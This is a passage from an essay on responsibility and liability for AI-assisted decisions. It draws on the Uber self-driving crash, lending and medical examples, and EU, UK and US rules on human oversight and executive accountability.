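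Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while the test software was driving, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the crew from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the test unit had no formal safety plan. Uber could have used cabin video to check whether its drivers were watching the road, but it rarely did.

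The driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control screen just before the crash.

The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Arithmetic supports this, since at 44 mph a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped in about 51 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.6 seconds. Chiodo and colleagues emphasise that the alert left her only 0.2 seconds, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for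 an alert.

An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on her and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. They overlook the settlement Uber reached with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

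By the four checks, the driver had a good deal of control. She could see the road, she had time to react, the brake and steering wheel overrode the software at once, and she had completed three weeks of training and 73 earlier runs on the route. But she could not stay alert indefinitely beside a machine that almost never needed her, and few people can. She could still have put the phone away, so it is fair to blame her for that. But her employer had left one bored person as the last safeguard against software faults it had failed to manage.

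The prosecution gave other safety drivers a reason to leave their phones alone, but it gave managers elsewhere no comparable reason to keep a second driver or find a way to leave the emergency braking on. Uber did restore the second driver and begin monitoring drivers' attention in real time, but before prosecutors had charged anyone.

### Doctors as liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar position in medicine. In the usual arrangement, an AI recommends a treatment and the doctor quickly checks that it seems sensible before deciding. The doctor can't see how the AI reached its recommendation but remains legally accountable for following it. Lawton and colleagues argue that liability then shifts towards the doctor, although the developer and the hospital made most of the choices that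 led to the error. They would prefer AI that supplies information for a discussion between doctor and patient.

The amount of money doctors would personally lose depends on the country. In England, the NHS covers negligence claims against its hospital doctors, so the cost falls on the public, but a complaint to the professional regulator still threatens the doctor's licence. Unlike Uber's driver, doctors can often get independent information by running another test or examining the patient again. The argument is strongest where they cannot, such as when an AI predicts the risk of a future illness from thousands of measurements.

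### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When dozens of people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example, because several programmers and executives had played a part in the overdoses it gave patients.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests separating the senses of "responsible" that such disputes confuse. A person can be a cause of the harm, have a duty attached to their role, be legally liable, or be morally to blame. Something is a cause, on this account, if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. In Tempe, the driver's inattention, the discarded tracking history and the disabled braking were all causes in this sense. Liability normally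 requires being a cause, but being a cause is not enough, so a person is not liable merely for being nearest the accident.

Some philosophers go further and argue that when a learning system causes harm, there can be a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The programmers did not write the rule that caused the error, the operator could not have foreseen the error, and the machine cannot bear responsibility.

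The strongest reply is that someone chose to use the system. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) argues that machines such as self-driving cars do not act independently, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do, which leaves much less room for gaps in responsibility. A head of lending may be unable to predict which applicants a model will wrongly refuse. But if tests show that it wrongly refuses 2% of sound applicants, and 50,000 of them apply each year, the head can foresee about 1,000 wrongful refusals. A person can answer for the decision to accept that number, or to launch without testing.

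The reply does not cover a manager who tests a model thoroughly and still misses a fault that nobody could have expected. The lender can compensate the victims, but punishing the manager would only deter use of the system. The reply also leaves open who should be held responsible when a committee approved the launch. A rule requiring lenders to name someone in advance, like the one for British banks, settles this, provided the named person could have stopped the launch.

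Courts can also divide liability without identifying a single culprit. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which workers could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one employer. The principle could still help divide liability between a lender and its supplier, though apportioning a model's errors would be harder than counting years of exposure.

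### What different set-ups let a person change

A "human in the loop" can have very different amounts of control. Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups using the idea, from the theory of computation, of a program that can pause and consult an outside source, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person, and a consultation counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the machine but not otherwise change its output, as when a route planner gives a driver one route to accept or refuse. In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and then the person makes one real choice that settles the result, such as picking one of several routes. In an involved interaction, the person gives input repeatedly and it affects what the machine does next, as when the driver answers a series of questions about where and how they want to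 travel.

The classification helps identify sham involvement. If a loan officer types comments that the model doesn't use, the officer's role is trivial monitoring at most, however many comments the lender collects. But the label is of little use in judging how much harm the person can prevent. Chiodo and colleagues describe the Uber car as trivial monitoring, yet its driver could brake and steer, and either might have saved a life.

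They favour involved interaction because it lets people see and influence more of the process. People who work interactively with AI get better results, which gives this some support. But they argue that such interaction also makes responsibility harder to trace. If an officer answers 20 questions and the model then refuses the loan, it may be unclear which answer or calculation was decisive. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but a lender that had kept the answers and the model could rerun the case with one answer changed and recover some of the missing information.

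A person's sense of responsibility also depends on having a choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI left only six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject every action. After a final emergency in which every option led to a crash, participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

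Participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had removed all the wrong ones. Limiting choice can therefore improve safety while leaving the overseer with nothing to do. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, so the formal right to refuse gave them little real choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer people pseudo-choices to keep them feeling responsible. An employer could do this easily, since giving people two buttons to choose between would apparently be enough to produce that feeling.

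### Moving liability outside the loop

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that a human in the loop can shield the company that made the AI from liability. American manufacturers have long defended themselves by blaming the user's mistakes, and asking users to supervise a product gives manufacturers more mistakes to blame. Suppose a faulty product causes its user $100,000 of harm, and a court finds the user 30% at fault for not stopping it. In most states the user recovers up to $70,000, but in the few that keep an older rule, they recover nothing. Contracts may limit the company's liability further.

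Tschider would shift liability to the people outside the loop, who select the data, design the model, and train, test and manage it. She proposes regulating that work and giving injured people a right to sue. This makes sense under the four checks for errors built into the model, because those who build and manage it have months to find such errors and the authority to fix them. It would also give the company a reason to make the product safer instead of adding another warning to pay attention.

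It works less well for errors that arise from how a customer uses the product. A supplier can't stop a lender from cutting its review team or applying a model built for mortgages to small business loans. The lender's managers are among the people outside the loop who could prevent those errors.

### What misplaced liability does to behaviour

People can avoid a job that makes them liable for a risk they cannot reduce, as some British bankers did when the senior managers' rules began. Those with the most savings and the best alternatives will be the first to refuse, which may leave the employer with reviewers who have less to lose or have not understood the risk.

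Reviewers who stay in the role may become too cautious. Suppose an AI approves 500 loans, 25 of them unsound, and a reviewer cannot tell which. A reviewer who must answer for every unsound loan can lower their own risk by refusing 100 of the applicants at random. On average, this stops five unsound loans but turns away 95 sound borrowers.

Blame can also discourage people from reporting errors. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units with more open and supportive nurse managers recorded more medication errors, probably because their staff were more willing to report them. If a lender punished reviewers for every wrong approval, its recorded errors might fall while the real number stayed the same, and the supplier would lose the reports it needed to correct the model.

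American aviation limits this problem by partly separating reporting from punishment. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Investigators still need to establish causes. NHS guidance tells investigators not to use the word "cause" because staff associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues criticise this advice, arguing that nobody can understand how a patient came to harm without identifying the causes.

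### When a reviewer deserves blame

Blame is still justified when a reviewer passed all four checks for the error in question, knew what the job required, and took less care than a competent colleague would have taken in the same conditions. An example is an officer who had ten minutes for a file and could read a payslip, but approved the refusal without opening the file. Chiodo and colleagues are wary of holding the human liable, but they make an exception for deliberately malicious or seriously negligent conduct. They add that designers should build in safeguards against such conduct.

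An employer can test what competent colleagues would have done by giving the same file to several of them. If eight out of ten miss the error, the fault probably lies in the screen, the training or the workload. The comparison is less useful for misconduct that anyone could avoid. If eight out of ten safety drivers watched television, their employer would have a serious supervision problem, but each driver could still have chosen not to watch.

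A reviewer who cannot control the outcome can still be truthful about the check. An officer with 20 seconds per file cannot review it properly, but can say so and decline to certify that a review took place. Signing a false certificate hides the problem from the one manager who could fix it. It is fair to hold the officer responsible for signing the false certificate, and to hold the manager who set the 20-second target responsible for the refusals that followed.

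## How current rules assign responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

European and British law distinguish between a person who takes part in a decision and one who is merely present, as does an officer who refuses to certify a 20-second glance as a review. Some rules on AI-assisted decisions require a person to take part. Others make a named manager answerable for the result, or help victims recover money from an organisation. The table shows where each rule stood in early December 2026. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum for a large company is the higher figure.

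| Rule | Who must do what | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection regulation, Article 22 | Organisations must not leave significant decisions wholly to a machine, with three exceptions | The organisation, up to €20 million or 4% | Applies since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations must let people contest automated decisions and reach a human | The organisation, up to £17.5 million or 4% | Applies since February 2026 |
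| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers must make oversight possible, and users must assign competent people to it | The supplier or user, up to €15 million or 3% | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Named managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | The manager, and separately the firm | Applies since 2016, with no special rule for AI |
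| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove fault | Whoever was at fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers must compensate people whom defective products injure | Usually the manufacturer | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Defendants may not argue that the AI acted autonomously | Whoever loses the lawsuit | Applies since January 2026 |

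Rules that require a human reviewer fine the reviewer's employer, not the reviewer, if the review is missing or a sham. These fines therefore have the same weaknesses as other corporate fines.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. A lender can comply by involving a person, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. It can also fully automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant contest the decision and put their case to a human.

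A reviewer who steps in only on request will correct few errors, because most applicants never ask. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them contest the decision, and the reviewer reverses 60% of those refusals, only 30 of the 1,000 get their loans.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

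Britain has already relaxed its version of the EU rule. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A British lender can make such decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The lender must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

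If the human reviewer is a sham, an EU lender may therefore have had no right to make the decision. In Britain the decision itself may be lawful, but a lender that believed a human had made it has probably not offered the applicant the required safeguards.

### How a token reviewer fails the test

The EU's data-protection authorities explained in guidance endorsed in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Under the British Act, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's reliability or income. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

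In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the EU test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court held that this review was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them.

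In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

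The number of overrides can help a regulator spot a token reviewer. Suppose a lender's officers review 10,000 outputs, about 1% of which are wrong, and change three. Even if all three changes were right, the officers caught only about 3% of the errors. The regulator also needs an estimate of the error rate, because a very accurate AI needs few overrides.

The legal tests cover the conditions of the review, not its results. A reviewer can have authority, competence and a full file and still miss most errors. The Greek teachers had all three, but left about half of an obvious marking error uncorrected. A lender could satisfy a court that its human review was genuine without ever measuring what errors its reviewers catch.

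### The AI Act's postponed oversight duties

The EU AI Act sets more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

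Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, would have had the necessary competence and presumably the authority. But an EU regulator could argue that an employer who gives reviewers no time to open the file has not given them the necessary support.

EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, lists the AI Act as in force, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date for lending and hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to check compliance. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms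 that the new dates apply to organisations using AI as well as to suppliers.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that buys a credit model in November 2027 and does not change its design could use it for years without meeting Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether they change or not. The exemption gives private lenders a reason to buy early and keep old models. It could also lead to disputes about whether many small updates add up to a significant change.

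The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding. A lender that ran a poor course for its reviewers would have a better defence under the new wording.

### Which British manager answers for AI

Britain's regime for senior managers applies to AI as it does to everything else in a financial firm. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA has consistently said it does not intend to write AI-specific rules. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in a report of 20 January 2026, concluding that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior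 managers need before they use AI that could harm customers.

The FCA told the committee that individuals in firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. That overstates the law, because managers who took reasonable steps are not liable. Lawyers quoted in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) warned that gaps in the rules could leave managers held responsible for AI failures.

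It may be hard to tell which manager is responsible. The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in practice to be on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, while the chief risk officer oversees the firm's risk controls. But it thinks the head of a business area could not avoid responsibility by blaming either of them. For example, a head of lending who uses AI to refuse applicants is still responsible for lending, even if someone else installed the software.

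The law firm Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the uncertainty about reasonable steps with the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot. Advisers have warned that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the manager's employer has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

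The manager's liability would depend largely on what the pilot measured. If the tool fails in 5% of cases, rechecking 100 randomly chosen outcomes has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one failure. A manager who measured only speed would have missed this easily available evidence. A manager who found the failures and launched the tool anyway would have to show that the safeguards were good enough for the number of people at risk. In either case, the regulator could judge the manager's decisions without knowing why the tool failed.

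The same reasoning partly answers a common industry complaint, reported in HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect that understanding. A manager who could not explain the mathematics could still find out how often the model is wrong, which applicants it fails and how to switch it off. But the objection is stronger when a supplier refuses to provide this information. Addleshaw Goddard notes that detailed checks on a proprietary system may be unrealistic, and the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools.

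Leaving the standard unclear also has a drawback. Addleshaw Goddard says the committee appears to have received evidence that fear of personal liability may be slowing the use of AI in some areas. That fear harms customers if it keeps out a tool that is faster and makes fewer mistakes than staff, though it benefits them if the tool is untested.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and responses from firms and consumer groups. It found that one in five British adults was already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

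According to S&W's *The Mills Review and AI governance*, the Review describes the human role shifting from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as AI becomes more autonomous. A loan officer who approves or rejects each output is an approver. An observer watches the system run and may never see an individual application, so a rule that requires meaningful review of each decision cannot be applied to this role. Responsibility then rests with the firm and its named managers, who must prevent harm through testing, monitoring and limits on what the system may do.

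Mills told Health & Protection that the framework was designed for decisions "made by people, approved by people", with named individuals accountable for them, and that "AI changes this". The Review still found that the overall framework "remains sound", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The two statements are consistent because they describe different stages, and Health & Protection reports that the Review found the foundations sound where AI supports human decisions. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the Review also wants regulators to stop supervising only firm by firm, because many firms depend on the same AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the Review says that regulation will have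 to evolve as AI changes the industry.

Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, supported keeping the existing framework but asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" where AI is used in important retail services.

CMS's *The Mills Review* says the existing framework may come under increasing strain as AI moves from assisting people towards greater autonomy. The Mills Review itself recommended that the FCA monitor this shift and adapt its rules.

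### Reasonable steps for a model that keeps changing

The FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. The guidance collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms and from projects in which firms test AI with the FCA's help. It concentrates on the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

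The FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to follow up with closer supervision and enforcement, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. In November the regulator set out its approach to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks and transactions with little supervision. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulatory obligations stay with the financial business and its senior managers.

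David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in an opinion article that the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Examples of good practice help a manager whose situation resembles one of them, but they are less useful if they don't specify how much testing is enough.

That question is hardest to answer for a model that its supplier changes every week. A lender that tests such a model once a quarter checks about one version in 13, and may not know which version refused a particular applicant. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the settings or the documents it consulted. A manager who took every sensible step before launch could therefore still be unable to show what the system was doing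 on the day it went wrong.

Weekly testing is possible but takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the model normally gets 2% of refusals wrong and an update raises this to 5%. In a random sample of 400 refusals, the lender would expect to find about 20 errors instead of eight, a difference too large to attribute to chance in most weeks. If each file takes ten minutes, rechecking 400 would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly all the working time of two full-time employees. Rechecking 40 would take about seven hours, but the expected number of errors would rise only from 0.8 to two, an increase that is easy to miss.

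A lender could instead require the supplier by contract to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the lender has tested the new one. This costs less than constant rechecking, but it delays security fixes and improvements, and a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. The TSB case suggests that a manager who simply accepts the supplier's word that an update is safe would be in a weak position, but it leaves open which of the other options would be enough.

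### Making the organisation pay

Organisations cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. In October 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). But victims seeking compensation usually have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Both can be difficult to prove when the evidence is inside a model owned by another company.

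The European Commission tried to reduce this difficulty with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company disproved the link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims still depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

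The proposal would have done little for applicants whose cases a person had decided. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human who had only taken an AI's advice into account, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to the human in the usual way. A lender could therefore have prevented applicants from using the new rules by adding a human reviewer. The human's decision also may not explain the error. An officer who accepts a misleading score in good faith may have done nothing wrong, and the applicant would still need evidence of how the model produced the score.

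The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

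A manufacturer is still liable for a defective product when a human reviewer also makes a mistake. Suppose diagnostic software wrongly clears a scan, a doctor misses the error, and the patient suffers €100,000 of harm. If the software was defective, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital. This rule partly addresses Tschider's concern that a human in the loop shields the company that made the AI. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

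But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own. Someone refused a mortgage because of a faulty credit model normally has no claim under it, so it gives the makers of lending and hiring software little reason to prevent wrongful refusals.

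California's AB 316 covers a broader range of harm but changes less. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A supplier sued over a wrongful refusal could therefore still blame the lender's reviewer.

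The argument that California's AB 316 rules out was already weak. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Under AB 316, Californians don't have to defeat the same argument in each case, but they still have to prove the rest of their claim.

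### Proposals to punish AI executives

Current laws on the most advanced AI mostly penalise companies. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that break its safety and transparency rules, but it does not make their executives personally liable.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill that Congress did not pass, would have covered executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, in any industry. An executive who negligently allowed the company to break the law could have gone to prison for up to a year for a first offence. A civil violation would have been enough if it affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or a state. Unlawful refusals by a credit model might have qualified if they affected enough people.

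The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about how the AI works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for using it carefully. This makes sense for errors the professional could have spotted, but if an error was hidden in the model, the client would be left to sue the professional even though only the developer was able to correct it.

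Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 offers a narrower model for executives. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for the information it gives the regulator. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from withholding information or giving false answers. An executive can control the honesty of these reports much more fully than every output of an AI.

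Australia's government plans mandatory safety standards for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and a new regulator to enforce them. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) reports that the Australian lawyer Avinash Singh describes the reforms as creating a "failure to prevent" offence for which a company or an individual could be responsible. Singh doubts that criminal law is suited to unpredictable AI behaviour. His concern is serious if prosecutors need to prove only that harm occurred, but weaker if defendants can avoid liability by showing they took reasonable precautions. An executive can test a system and limit its powers without predicting everything it will do.

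Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, argued for personal liability in Fortune in October 2026. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives stand to make billions from decisions whose risks fall on others, while corporate fines are "just another line item". He wants consequences for executives who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

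Tsetis answers the objection that liability would stifle innovation with his own experience. Being legally responsible for a product that people swallowed kept him awake, he writes, and made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. He says it also helped to earn customers' trust. One successful company is weak evidence, because his essay leaves out founders whom the risk deterred. He also has a financial interest in the question, since personal liability could either slow the companies he has invested in or make the public more willing to use their products.

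Tsetis's proposal for AI is milder than the American supplement law he cites as a model. That law treats supplements as a kind of food, so the responsible corporate officer doctrine applies, and executives can be liable for violations they did not know about. For AI, Tsetis mostly emphasises what leaders knew. A rule based on knowledge is fairer to executives who were deceived or unlucky, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that knowledge, as they did against Richard Scrushy.

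It could also discourage people from asking questions. Tsetis says that liable leaders make sure problems reach them early. But a prudent executive who is liable only after a written warning arrives may prefer that nobody write one. A negligence standard removes that advantage, because failing to ask what any competent executive would have asked is a breach.

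## The two responses compared on one lending system

A lender that must employ human reviewers has to act before any harm occurs, whereas a manager who is personally liable faces a sanction only afterwards. Economists use "regulation" for a duty to take precautions in advance and "liability" for a duty to pay for harm. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four criteria for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

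For AI-assisted lending, the criteria conflict. A lender usually knows its applicants and its credit model better than a regulator does, which favors liability because it lets the lender choose the precautions. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after harm, while reviewers must also check sound decisions. But a manager could never pay for thousands of wrongful refusals, and applicants who don't know that a refusal was wrong won't sue. Both problems weaken liability but don't affect a precaution that a regulator enforces directly.

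Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the conflict mathematically. If x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Someone who owns y and faces a lawsuit with probability q instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

and so spends too little whenever lawsuits are uncertain or the harm exceeds their assets. A regulator avoids this problem but cannot see each party's h, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The least dangerous parties then spend too much and the most dangerous too little.

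In Shavell's numerical example, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better if each party has $60,000 and a 50% chance.

Using both responses is often best. When the threat of lawsuits is strongest, the required spending can fall to $70, because most parties will spend more than that to avoid liability. It has to stay at $86.12 when the threat is weakest, and liability then adds nothing. By this reasoning, a regulator could require only light review from lenders whose managers expect to be held liable for errors, but would need a stricter rule where managers expect to avoid liability.

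Shavell noted that complying with regulations does not generally protect against liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that it sometimes should, because courts make mistakes and the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit can discourage companies from starting useful activities. A lender that met a review standard might therefore deserve a lower penalty, or none. But full protection would remove its reason to do anything beyond the standard, a serious drawback if the required reviewers catch few errors.

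### Whether the AI's user or its maker should pay

Liability also has to be divided between the organisation that uses an AI and the company that makes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell's later work to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that escapes liability will invest too little in doing so. The paper argues that the person who approves an AI's last step is currently exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

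Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make an AI, and a user who decides how much effort to put into judging each case. A wrong decision harms somebody else. To the user, full effort is worth

user's share of liability × (1 − accuracy the user believes in) × harm that effort prevents when the AI is wrong

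Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and full effort would prevent €1,000 of harm whenever it is wrong. A fully liable user who knows the AI's accuracy values that effort at €100, which is also its value to society. The manufacturer also has the right incentive, because such a user will pay more for an AI that lowers their expected liability. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore find full user liability optimal when users judge accuracy correctly.

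A user who believes that the AI is right 95% of the time values the same effort at only €50, so they check too little. Making the manufacturer pay half the damages would reduce that value to €25, so the direct effect of sharing liability is that the user checks even less. Sharing liability can help only by changing what the manufacturer does. If users' confidence rises faster than true accuracy, the manufacturer profits from making the AI more accurate than is worthwhile. A share of the liability reduces that excess, and users may then check more because the AI is less reliable. If confidence rises more slowly than accuracy, the manufacturer invests too little in accuracy, and sharing liability may or may not correct this.

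Other factors may lead users to neglect checking. The students in Skitka's simulator underestimated their automated aid's accuracy and still missed its errors, whereas in this model, people who underestimate an AI check too much.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, are less favourable to holding the operator (the person using the AI) liable, because they assume that buyers cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. Buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see, so a developer that faces no liability has no reason to make it. A liable developer does invest, but the operator can then follow the AI's advice and leave the developer to pay for the harm. Operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to check the advice.

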